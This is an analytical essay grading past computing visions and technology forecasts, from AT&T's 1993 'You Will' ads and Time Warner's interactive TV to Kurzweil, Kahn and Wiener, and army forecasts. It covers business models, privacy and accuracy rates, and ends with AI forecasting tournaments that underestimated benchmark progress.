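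| Prediction | Function | Form | Provider | Main suppliers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow a book from far away | Hit | Hit | Miss | Amazon, public libraries |
| Cross the country without asking for directions | Hit | Hit | Miss | Google, Apple |
| Send a fax from the beach | Hit | Partial | Partial | Phone makers, mobile networks |
| Pay a toll without slowing down | Hit | Partial | Miss | Road authorities |
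| Buy concert tickets from a cash machine | Hit | Miss | Miss | Ticket websites |
| Renew a driving licence at a cash machine | Hit | Miss | Miss | Government websites |
| Tuck a baby in from a phone booth | Hit | Miss | Partial | Apple, Meta, mobile networks |
| Take a phone call on the wrist | Hit | Hit | Partial | Apple, mobile networks |
| Attend a meeting in bare feet | Hit | Hit | Miss | Zoom, Microsoft |
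| Watch a chosen film at any time | Hit | Hit | Miss | Netflix, Amazon |
| Study with a classmate far away | Hit | Hit | Miss | Zoom, Google |
| Consult another doctor at a distance | Hit | Hit | Miss | Medical software firms |
| Keep an eye on the home while away | Hit | Hit | Miss | Amazon, Google |
| Do business in an unknown language | Hit | Hit | Miss | Google, Apple |
| Have an assistant who lives in the computer | Partial | Partial | Miss | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
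| Check out a whole supermarket cart at once | Partial | Partial | Miss | A few retailers |
| Carry a medical history in a wallet | Partial | Miss | Miss | Hospitals, Apple |

Fourteen of the 17 functions and nine of the forms are hits, but AT&T isn't the main supplier of any of them. Earlier graders found much the same. Mitchell (2011), in *How Tom Selleck predicted the future of tech*, judged that all twelve predictions he counted in one set of the advertisements had come true, and that only the promise about AT&T was truly inaccurate. *With Innovation, You Will* (2025), a blog post about a montage of the advertisements, counts 14 technologies and dates the last of them to 2025, when Apple released its AirPods Pro 3 earphones. It rates medical records as having fallen furthest short.

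AT&T's 1993 campaign got the form of some technologies wrong because, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED pointed out, it projected the future onto the equipment of the early 1990s. People in the campaign bought tickets from cash machines and made video calls from pay phones. AT&T's promise about its own role similarly assumed that the owner of a telephone network would still sell most of the services on it, as it did in 1993. On the internet, a company can sell to customers over a network it doesn't own, so Netflix needs phone and cable companies only to carry its films.

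### A business forecast that failed

In 1993, phone and cable companies planned to deliver much of this future through the television set. Elmer-DeWitt (2010), in *The Info Highway*, looked back at his Time magazine cover story from that April. The story called the internet, which then had fewer than 15 million users, the "dark horse" in a race these companies were leading. Nobody had settled who would build the network, and a New York Times article in Elon University's collection describes Al Gore, the incoming vice-president, and AT&T's chief executive arguing about it.

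The cable and media company Time Warner had the best-known plan for interactive television. In 1993 one of its executives predicted that a single interactive channel would give viewers instant access to programmes and replace the video recorder (Elon/Pew Predictions Database). In 1994 the company launched a trial in Orlando, Florida, called the Full Service Network, which let subscribers order films, shop or send for a pizza with a remote control. The network's president, Tom Feige, planned to reach 85% of Time Warner's 9 million subscribers by 1998. He told Wired, "There has to be more revenue" (Elon/Pew Predictions Database).

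The revenue had to be large because the equipment was expensive. *Interactive Television*, an article from the period, reports that only seven houses were connected in January 1995, after a year's delay, and that each had a custom-made computer costing several thousand dollars. In The Moscow Times' *Infobahn Still a Distant Prospect*, one analyst claimed that Time Warner was spending $15,000 per subscriber. The company wouldn't give a figure, but replied that a prototype obviously costs much more than the final network.

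Even the final network looked expensive. Florida Trend's *Business Beat* cites a late-1994 Forrester Research estimate of about $1,200 per household. For 85% of Time Warner's subscribers, this comes to about $9 billion. To recover $1,200 in five years, ignoring interest, the company would have needed an extra $20 a month from each household after costs. If it kept $2 from each film, each household would have had to rent ten more films a month.

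Time Warner gave up on its interactive television network in 1997. Time magazine, which the company owned, wrote that the network might have been "the most expensive pizza-delivery system ever invented". Pyungho Kim's study of interactive television as a failed technology also covers a network planned by the phone company Bell Atlantic, so Time Warner was not the only company to make this mistake.

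The forecast was right about function, since people now order films and pizzas from the sofa, but wrong about the date and mostly wrong about the provider. Some of the work was still useful. Syndeo Institute's *FSN* reports that two of the network's developers went on to found TiVo, which made the first digital video recorder. Time Warner was also testing a cable modem called Road Runner by the mid-1990s, and cable companies have since earned a great deal by selling internet connections. Time Warner's executives had thought hard about who would pay, but they were wrong, mainly about what people would pay a cable company for.

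### What the nine visions said about money

| Vision | Who pays | Price | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Navigator, Nielsen's noncommand interfaces, Starfire, Anti-Mac | Nobody named | None | Not a theme |
| Ubiquitous computing (Weiser) | A manufacturer, by implication | None | The people it describes |
| "You Will" | AT&T's customers | None | Not a theme |
| Software agents (Maes) | Nobody named | None | Left open |
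| Ambient intelligence (Ducatel and colleagues) | Several possibilities, including advertisers | None | Ordinary people should have control |
| *Being Human* (Harper and colleagues) | Nobody named | None | A question for research |

None of the nine visions gave a price. The only payer Weiser implied was the manufacturer that tagged Sal's lost manual to avoid requests for help. This makes business sense, because a tag could cost less than answering e-mails. But it explains who would pay for only one of the hundreds of machines he wanted in each room.

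Ducatel and colleagues did best. In 2001 they listed several ways ambient intelligence might enter the market, including selling equipment cheaply to build up a large number of users and offering free services paid for by advertisers who wanted people's attention. Companies later used both methods on a huge scale. But the list has no figures, and the four stories don't show what either method would be like for Maria or Carmen; for example, no advertisements interrupt Maria in her hotel room.

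### Who ended up paying

Advertisers pay for most of the free services that now do what the visions described. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, or 73% of its revenue. Meta earned about $196 billion, or 98%. These figures come from the companies' financial reports.

A free service's income from advertising is roughly

people × minutes per person × advertisements per minute × price per advertisement

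Suppose a million people use a free app for 30 minutes a day and see one advertisement a minute, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. The app earns $150,000 a day. If a new design keeps each person on the app for three more minutes a day, the app earns another $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, at little extra cost. An app with a monthly fee would earn nothing extra from its existing users for those minutes.

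Advertisers also pay more per advertisement if the company knows who is likely to buy, so it has a reason to collect data as well as to hold people's attention. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more advertisements than the year before and charged 9% more for each on average, so its advertising revenue grew by 22%. The figures don't show how much of this came from longer visits, since the number of users also grew.

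The incentive to hold people's attention conflicts with Weiser's aim of calm computing, because a service that people barely notice has few chances to show them advertisements. But advertising doesn't always reward long visits. Google's search engine, for example, earns money when someone clicks on an advertisement and leaves. Subscription companies also want people to keep watching, because bored customers cancel.

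App stores and subscriptions supply most of the rest. Apple's App Store handled payments for programmers and originally took 30% of the price of each paid app. In the year to September 2025, Apple's services, which include these commissions and subscriptions, brought in about $109 billion of the company's $416 billion in revenue. Some of that services revenue comes from advertising too. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in its browser, according to evidence in an American antitrust case. Netflix, which offers the video on demand that Time Warner promised in Orlando, earned about $45 billion in 2025, mostly from monthly fees.

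### Why smart speakers lost money

Amazon sold its Echo speakers cheaply and hoped to earn the money back when people used them. A speaker breaks even only if

profit margin × extra shopping ≥ loss on the sale + cost of answering requests

Suppose Amazon sells a speaker for $20 less than it costs to make, then spends $5 a year for five years answering its owner's requests. To recover that $45 at a 5% margin, Amazon would need the owner to buy $900 worth of things they wouldn't have bought otherwise. Someone who mostly asks for songs and the weather won't do this, and every request adds a little to the cost.

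The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. The business makes Kindles and television sticks as well as smart speakers, so the speakers' share of the loss is unclear. Advertising is awkward on a speaker because everybody in the room has to wait for the advertisement to finish, whereas a screen can show one next to what someone is reading.

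Amazon now charges Americans $20 a month for Alexa+, or includes it in a Prime membership, which many people already have for the deliveries. Subscriptions may work better as a source of revenue than shopping did, but only 19% of smart-home device owners pay for one, according to Parks Associates. The smart home faced technical obstacles, but judging by Amazon's speakers, a household product can work and sell in large numbers without covering its costs.

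### People who did ask who would pay

In *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, expected advertising to make a lot of content free but thought most providers would still charge, according to an extract at Elon University. He was partly right. People pay for films and music, but search, maps, e-mail and social networks are mostly free. In 1996 Gates expected websites to be able to charge a cent or a few cents per page within a year. Few sites ever did, partly because card companies' fees on a payment can exceed the price of a page.

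Gates also suggested that advertisers might pay people "a nickel or a dollar" to look at an advertisement (Elon/Pew Predictions Database). This didn't happen, because advertisements bring in too little per person to cover such payments. In 2025, Meta's advertising revenue was about $56 for each of the about 3.5 billion people who used its apps each day. If Meta had given all of it away, the average user would have received 15 cents a day for looking at all the advertisements. Americans would have received considerably more, because advertisers pay more to reach them.

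Like AT&T, Gates predicted a product that other companies later supplied. His "wallet PC" was a pocket computer with maps, messages, a camera and digital keys. GeekWire's *The Road Ahead at 30* (2025) notes that Microsoft first tried to shrink the PC, and that by the time Microsoft changed its approach, Apple and Google were on their way to dominating the market.

The most accurate forecast of the internet's business model may have come from a critic. In the mid-1990s Jeff Johnson, chairman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, feared that large companies would take over the internet and fill it with advertisements and shopping. He wrote about this in "The Information Highway From Hell: A Worst Case Scenario". When KQED played him an old interview many years later, he said he and his colleagues had been savvy in a way "but still kind of naive".

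Around 2003, the ubiquitous computing researchers Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues described in *Disappearing Computers Everywhere* a world in which people lease ordinary objects for as long as they use them. A record company charges a few cents each time someone plays a CD, and a furniture dealer earns a commission when someone sits on the sofa. They noted that nobody could check thousands of tiny payments for mistakes. Pay-per-use has spread to rented scooters and cloud computing, but people still buy their sofas, so the vision was partly right.

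Bohn and colleagues were more accurate about car insurance. They predicted that premiums would depend on how, when and where someone drove, and that drivers who refused to share this information would pay considerably more. They warned that this price difference would limit the freedom of people on low incomes to refuse. Coroama (2006) later described a prototype, the Smart Tachograph, that billed drivers by how, when and where they drove. Several large American insurers now offer discounts to drivers who let an app or a device monitor them.

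Industry also considered the question. In 2005 Ellis and Potter, in *Ubiquity and Other Elements*, reported on PROFIT, a European project about business opportunities in ambient intelligence. In *Ubicomp Systems at 20*, Cáceres and Friday named "Who will pay" and who would manage the systems as the two main unsolved issues. They argued that advertising creates an unavoidable conflict between making money and protecting customers' privacy, and preferred that users pay for the computing they use. By 2012 existing companies already faced this conflict, so the argument was only partly a forecast.

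### Does a research paper need a business plan?

A scientist could reply that none of this was Weiser's job. In 1993 he wrote that researchers would overcome the technical problems, leaving psychological, social and business adaptation for later (Hong 2021, *Technofutures in Stasis*). This division of labour is reasonable, since a paper on eye tracking doesn't need to discuss prices, and a researcher's guess about prices twenty years ahead would probably be poor.

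The Liveboard, an electronic whiteboard, was already earning revenue in 1993, but it was the only one of PARC's ubiquitous computing devices to reach the market in Weiser's lifetime. In 1996 he left to found Tacit, whose first product was meant to keep information up to date across several machines. The company struggled to find a market and closed after about a year. Weiser was right again about the function, which hundreds of millions of people now get from cloud services, often free or as part of a larger subscription.

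The defence works for Nielsen's survey and Maes's experiments, but less well for Weiser's twenty-year forecast, which could come true only if somebody bought the machines. Who pays also affects the design. If advertisers pay, the service has to attract attention and usually has to identify who is looking, whereas Weiser wanted machines to do these things only when people wished.

The charge that the visions neglected business models is therefore mostly correct, though Ducatel and colleagues are a partial exception. More attention to business may not have made the visions more accurate. AT&T, Time Warner and Gates all thought about how to make money as part of their work, yet AT&T and Time Warner were wrong about who would earn it.

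### Weiser's warnings about privacy

Weiser gave privacy much more thought than money. He called it perhaps the most important social issue his vision raised, and wrote that hundreds of networked sensors in every room could make past totalitarianism look like "sheerest anarchy". He also named the people who might misuse location data, including bosses, overzealous officials and marketing firms. Hong, who found a colleague's handwritten note on a draft reminding Weiser to at least acknowledge the issue, is too harsh in judging that the published article barely did so.

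These warnings came true. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting data on drivers' locations and driving habits without proper consent and selling it, with insurers using some of it to set premiums. US intelligence agencies also buy personal data from commercial brokers, according to a report the government declassified in 2023.

Weiser proposed two technical remedies. The first was encryption, which most websites and messaging apps now use. It stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't restrict what a company does with data its customers send it. A map service needs its user's location, and encryption can't prevent it from keeping a record.

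The second remedy was the "digital pseudonym", a substitute identity that lets people do business without handing over their card number or address. Phone payments work somewhat like this. The phone sends the shop a substitute number, which the card network matches to the real account, so the shop never sees the card number. The phone also sends a code that is valid for one purchase, so a thief who copies it can't use it again.

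Pseudonyms protect a location history much less well. If a phone identified only by a pseudonym spends every night at one house and every working day at one office, its owner probably lives at that house and works at that office. Cáceres and Friday cited research on this problem and concluded that "our routines betray us" even when the data is minimal.

Gates warned that linked credit, employment and sales records could give an "intrusively accurate picture" of someone's life, and he expected governments to set rules (Elon University). But he also thought networks could target advertisements without violating anyone's privacy, because a restaurant chain would learn only how many families of a certain kind had received one (Elon/Pew Predictions Database). Large advertising companies do withhold names from advertisers in much this way. Gates left out that the company choosing the advertisement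 has to know a lot about each household.

### What Sal can change and withhold

Weiser's account of user control has the same omission. Sal programs one of her own devices, and the people in her story decide what others may see.

| What people control in Weiser's story | Closest equivalent in 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sal programs a light to signal fresh coffee | Routines in a phone or speaker app | Partial |
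| Sal and Joe share their locations for a few weeks | Location sharing with chosen people | Hit |
| Sal and Joe give each other access to their screens | Screen sharing during a call | Hit |
| Mary decides how long others can read her biography | Profile settings, disappearing messages | Partial |
| Neighbours see tracks on a map instead of video | Doorbell cameras that passers-by can't refuse | Miss |

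Weiser predicted fairly accurately what people would be able to hide from each other. A phone's owner can share a location with one friend for an hour, which is as precise as anything Sal does in Weiser's scenario. The exception is the doorbell camera, because the people it records have no say in what its owner does with the footage.

But Sal's story contains no company that stores her data and earns money from it. In 2026 most of the sharing in the table goes through such a company, and users have far less control over what it learns. Amazon used to let owners of some Echo speakers keep their voice recordings on the device, but withdrew the option in March 2025, shortly before releasing Alexa+. Owners can still turn off the microphone with a button, which meets Ducatel and colleagues' demand for an off switch within reach of ordinary people, but then the speaker can't respond to spoken requests.

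When users can easily refuse tracking, companies can lose a lot of money. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. In November 2023 Meta began offering Europeans ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram for about €10 a month. People who wanted to keep their data to themselves had to pay more, as Bohn and colleagues had expected would happen with insurance. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, ruling that the offer didn't give users a proper choice.

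Contracts now also govern who controls the devices themselves. Cáceres and Friday asked who should control a thermostat on a smart power grid if the owner wants to be comfortable and the electricity company wants to save energy. On a hot day in August 2022, Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado. They had joined a scheme that paid them $100 at the start and $25 a year, so they had in some sense agreed to this, though many were surprised.

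The visions therefore overrated how much control users would have over companies, but mostly not how much they would have over what other people see. They also overrated how many people would use the control they have over programming. Sal sets up her coffee signal on her first day at work, while many people in 2026 have a phone that could run such a routine but never create one.

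## How does this record compare with other technology forecasts?

*Being Human*, the book that came out of Microsoft Research's 2007 meeting near Seville, started from what people value, while most of the nine visions started from a device. Its subtitle included the year 2020. Harper and colleagues described five broad changes. Computers would no longer have a single kind of interface, people would depend on them more, and everyone would be in touch almost constantly. Records of everyday life would last, and ordinary people would create more with digital tools.

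Four of the five describe 2026 well. The exception is the one about the interface. Harper and colleagues thought a computer would more likely be embedded in furniture, doors, clothing or packaging than in "a recognisable 'box'", but most people now spend hours a day looking at a phone, which is such a box.

The book's more specific claims did much worse. The table grades ten of them on function only.

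| Claim | By 2020 | In 2026 | Visible in 2008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of computers per user | Miss | Miss | Partly |
| Very few people without access to a mobile phone | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Screens that fold or roll up | Partial | Partial | In laboratories |
| Displays in clothes | Miss | Miss | In laboratories |
| "Gigantic" digital footprints | Hit | Hit | Yes |
| People make "home-brewed" applications | Miss | Partial | Yes, by combining web services |
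| Widespread living with robots comes only after 2020 | Hit | No grade | Yes, as no change |
| Designers can stop worrying about old people who are new to the web | Miss | Partial | Yes |
| A phone pointed at a building or product explains it | Partial | Hit | In laboratories |
| People monitor their own health with more devices | Hit | Hit | Yes |

Only three of the ten predictions had come true by 2020. The prediction of "thousands of computers" per person failed by a wide margin. Manufacturers ship roughly 30 billion microcontrollers, the small processors inside cars and appliances, each year. If each lasts ten years, there are about 300 billion, or fewer than 40 per person. The claim about old people was less safe than it looked. A quarter of Americans aged 65 and over still didn't use the internet in early 2021, according to Pew Research Center, even though the retirees of 2020 were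 expected to have used computers at work.

Even the book's figures for its own time were doubtful. Harper and colleagues wrote that almost a third of the world's population carried a mobile phone, and that 77% of Africans had one. Africa had about a seventh of the world's population, so if both figures were right, Africans would have been about three times as likely to have a phone as people elsewhere.

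### Insight, vagueness or a short horizon?

The broad changes seem more accurate than the detailed claims partly because they are harder to get wrong. For example, nobody can say how large a footprint has to be to count as "gigantic." Harper and colleagues also phrased many of their thoughts about the future as questions, which can be well chosen but can't turn out false. The part of the book on the five changes has more than 60 of them.

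The short horizon also helped. The meeting took place 13 years before 2020, whereas Weiser was looking 20 years ahead. By early 2008 people already had YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and the iPhone, and the book discusses all four. Of the three hits in the table, two continued trends already visible in 2008, and the third, about robots, predicted that something wouldn't happen yet.

Some of the book's questions show insight. Harper and colleagues asked whether people would have a right to have information removed from their digital footprints. Six years later, the European Union's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to remove some results about them. Harper and colleagues also noticed drivers blindly following satellite navigation, and argued that people and intelligent machines would need to be able to question each other and answer back. That argument describes what is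 useful about a chatbot, and it has held up better than anything in the book about smart fabrics.

In 2021 Kaye and colleagues held a panel on the book at CHI, the field's main conference. They asked how well it had recognised trends and shaped HCI, which major trends it had missed, how valuable it had been, and what this implied for a possible vision of 2035. Three of the five panellists had edited the book, so the panel was partly a self-review.

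### A hundred forecasts from 1967

Outside graders have tested much larger sets of predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate all 100. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely.

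Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight judges from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that it hadn't happened yet. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule was fairly strict. If six judges gave a forecast a 2, one gave it a 1 and one thought it was wrong and gave it a 4, it averaged 2.125 and failed.

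Kahn and Wiener did best on cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and uses for lasers. Their worst forecasts included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted their 100 forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

Unlike the authors of the visions, Kahn and Wiener gave a hint of their confidence, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. If that means a 90% chance for each forecast, their Brier score was

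(45 × 0.01 + 55 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.45

Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant something like 65 to 90%, but thought the harsher reading was more probable. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to predict "any particular aspect" of the future. Ducatel and colleagues later said much the same about their four stories.

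The nine visions, all about computing, may compare badly with the 80% for computing partly because they were more specific than the forecasts. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the four best-rated forecasts, doesn't specify the device, the task or the supplier. Weiser's office full of scrap-paper pads would have made it true, and so did the ordinary PCs he wanted to replace. Albright suggested another reason for the good result, that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Both explanations are plausible, and both fit Weiser, who did well when he extended a hardware trend and badly when he described what an office would look like.

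### Machines are easier to predict than their effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made before electronic computers existed with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

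Weiser's article follows the same pattern, since the gigahertz processor he predicted arrived on time but the calm he hoped for never came with it. Muehlhauser formed a similar impression from reading many old predictions, which he described in *Futurism's Track Record*. He found futurists fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, though they often expected it too early. They had shown little ability to predict social consequences or which working prototypes would become popular products.

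In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko blamed failed forecasts on the difficulty of knowing what people will want to do with an invention. He also warned that new technologies often strengthen old ones. The number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, though many people had expected railways to replace them, because passengers and goods still had to get to the station. He made the same argument about telecommuting and travel, since people who communicate more also tend to travel more. Pointing at icons, which Shneiderman defended in the agents debate, similarly persisted for decades.

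### Why military forecasts scored 76%

The best results come from the US Army. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected predictions about 2020 made between 1991 and 2000 in five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on future warfare, an Army project and an adventure novel by an intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". Ten senior Army scientists then made 637 assessments of whether the statements had come true, with partial credit allowed.

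The average score was 76%, and 81% of the statements scored at least half. Kott and Perconti also calculated that 89% of the statements pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress. This third measure is very generous, because a technology that researchers have pursued for thirty years without finishing would pass. In a 2025 summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, they put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition.

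Kott and Perconti's rule for success explains much of the result. They counted a prediction as correct if, in any developed country, a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. This was sensible because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, and they wanted to grade the technology rather than the politics. But the rule removes most of the difficulty of predicting consumer technology, because it doesn't require wide adoption. Of the fifteen claims from the European scenarios, seven are hits in 2026 and six are partial hits, mostly because only some people have the technology. If all six counted as hits, the scenarios would score 13 out of 15, or 87%.

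Kott and Perconti also found a score of 87%, by coincidence, for forecasts of military information technologies, such as sensors and command systems. Forecasts of technologies with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles, scored 65%. The gap is statistically significant, though less strongly if a score of exactly one half counts as a failure. Together with Albright's result, this is decent evidence that forecasts about information technologies do better than forecasts about heavy objects. Kott and Perconti thought the reasons for the gap were "far from obvious".

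Kott and Perconti left out vague statements, which made the rest easier to judge but probably also raised the score by removing some bad forecasts. They deleted qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made", which penalized careful forecasters. Some sources contradicted each other, so they couldn't all be right. One predicted that no ground or air vehicle would carry a laser weapon, while two others predicted airborne lasers that could destroy aircraft. The experts assessed the forecasts about two years before 2020, so some still had time to come true. All ten experts worked for the Army, and Kott and Perconti ran its research laboratory, so they had some interest in finding that long-range forecasts are useful for planning research.

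Kott went further in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019), arguing that numerical performance can be even easier to forecast. He measured the destructive energy that weapons from longbows to tanks can deliver per second, relative to their weight. This measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. Someone extending the trend in 1800 would have expected roughly a threefold improvement by 1900, but on Kott's own figures it was about 36-fold, even though the curve looks smooth in hindsight.

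Other studies of long-range forecasts report very different success rates. Kott and Perconti cite one in which experts predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years and the other nine wouldn't. The experts were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Coin tosses would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty. Kott and Perconti also cite Fye and colleagues, who found that 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 or 39% of shorter-range ones.

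Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by six years either way. Apple's butler would fail, because the film was made in 1987 and set in 2010, and the window would close in about 2017, still several years too soon. Sal's traffic warnings would also fail if 2011 counts as a predicted year, because drivers in Tokyo had them 15 years before that. The second result seems perverse for a prediction with a deadline, and it shows how much the choice of rule can affect the score.

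### Is Kurzweil right 86% of the time or 7%?

The widest disagreement is about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has published predictions about computing, medicine and other fields since the 1980s. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, claimed that 86% of 147 predictions had come true, counting 115 as correct and including another 12 that were off by only a year or two. A software engineer then checked the list Diamandis had cited and found that 4 of the 59 gradable predictions, or 7%, were correct.

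The engineer read each prediction literally. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. The engineer accepted the books but marked the prediction wrong, because Kurzweil's "and" required all four sizes. A more lenient grader might have said that computers had become much smaller and more varied, which was the point. But lenient grading makes it hard to say what would have counted as wrong. Some of the four hits were easy predictions, such as that the world economy would keep growing.

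Kurzweil's 1999 predictions had a middling record when volunteers graded them. Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that they rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true as false, counting weakly true and weakly false ones. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The engineer objected that volunteers could skip predictions, so adding up all their votes doesn't give a meaningful percentage.

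Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was defending long-range forecasts about AI, so he wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. One advantage of choosing these writers is that people remember them for their stories rather than for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction, and offered readers $5 for each entry they got corrected. Most of the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead.

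| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out the unclear ones | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the higher percentages and called the overall record "fine". He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people in 2014 would read documents and books on a phone screen. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. On the predictions that Arb rated as difficult, Heinlein got only 1 of 17 right, not counting one ambiguous prediction, while Asimov and Clarke got about half right.

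The engineer thought even these figures were too generous, because near misses should count as misses and Arb had credited some statements that could hardly be wrong. For example, one entry it rated "unambiguously right" was a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. By the same standard, *Being Human* would have dozens of correct predictions.

### Grading rules or better forecasters?

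Different grading rules seem to explain most of the dispute about Kurzweil, since graders scored much the same predictions anywhere from 7% to 86% correct. Scores for AT&T's "You Will" advertisements also vary with the rules, even with the same grader. The advertisements score 82% if only the function has to match, 53% if the device also has to match, and zero if AT&T also has to be the main supplier.

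Results also vary by forecaster. Using the same rules for each, the engineer gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10% and the programmer Steve Yegge about 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his settled bets. But these people were attempting different things. Yegge wrote mostly about the next five to ten years of his own industry. Caplan mainly bets against other people's rash claims, which makes him likely to win but reveals little about what the future will look like.

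The engineer concluded that the better forecasters knew their subject in depth and examined their old mistakes, while the worse ones applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft offer some support for this, since their internal memos of the 1990s were impressively accurate about the web. But the engineer chose the good forecasters from memory, which favours experts who happened to be right. Wise didn't select people this way and found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field.

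The visions fit Wise's findings better. Weiser, Maes and Nielsen were among the world's best-informed people on their subjects, yet Maes was about thirteen years early with her own mail agent. Expertise may help much more in predicting whether something can be built than whether people will want it.

### How the visions compare

The table lists some of these results beside the grades for the visions. The row for Sal and the European scenarios combines Sal's ten gadgets with the fifteen claims about Maria, Dimitrios, Carmen and Annette.

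| Forecasts | What counts as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, 1890–1940 (Wise) | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 (Albright) | Eight judges' average, by 2000 | About 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein (Karnofsky) | Clearly correct, unclear ones left out | 44% |
| Military technology, 1990s (Kott and Perconti) | Exists and works somewhere | 76% |
| Nielsen, 1993 and 1996 | His own partial credit, lateness ignored | 71% |
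| Sal and the European scenarios | Ordinary people do it by the deadline | 20% |
| Sal and the European scenarios | Ordinary people do it by 2026 | 44% |
| "You Will", 1993 | Ordinary people do it by 2026 | 82% |

The Sal and Maria stories score 44%, almost exactly the same as Kahn and Wiener and the science-fiction writers. However, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts had to come true by 2000, while the 44% includes things built in the 15 or 16 years after the stories' deadline. At the deadline the stories scored 20%, which is much worse. On the other hand, the stories were presented as speculation, and each item in them is far more detailed than "pervasive business use of computers". The extra years favor the stories and the detail counts against them, but nobody knows how large these effects are. The evidence on other forecasts is also thin. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr)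 forecasts tend to be* describes a search for systematic evaluations of long-range forecasts that found only a few, all with many limitations.

Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy than comparisons across studies, because the same people graded both groups of forecasts by the same rule. Albright's judges and the Army's experts both found computing and information easier to forecast than other technologies. Wise found the effects of machines harder to forecast than the machines themselves. The visions show the same pattern Wise found, though their grades come from different rules and the difference can't be quantified. We can't use them to test whether computing is easier to forecast than other technologies, because they are all about computing.

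All these scores also leave out whatever nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti considered this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because failing to foresee a weapon is as bad for an army as waiting for one that never comes. The visions of computing missed things too. People now spend hours a day scrolling through short videos, mostly made by strangers, that software has chosen for them. None of the eight visions before *Being Human* describes anything much like this, but a grader who checks only their predictions will not count the omission against them.

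## What does the record imply for forecasts about AI?

Apple and Maes expected software to take over mail, meetings and research more than ten years before it could. Recent forecasters of AI have often made the opposite mistake, expecting new abilities years or even decades later than they came. Their forecasts of how people would use AI have a more mixed record. These forecasts are all easier to score than the visions because many come with dates and probabilities.

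### Where forecasters were too slow

In 2022 a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity collected predictions from 169 people. Some were specialists in AI or another relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests about world politics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers' review for the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172. Four of the 38 concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On those four, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

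The worst miss was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%, so their Brier scores on the question were about 0.95 and 0.84. The forecasts underestimated progress on all four AI questions. These aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because better language models drove the progress on each one.

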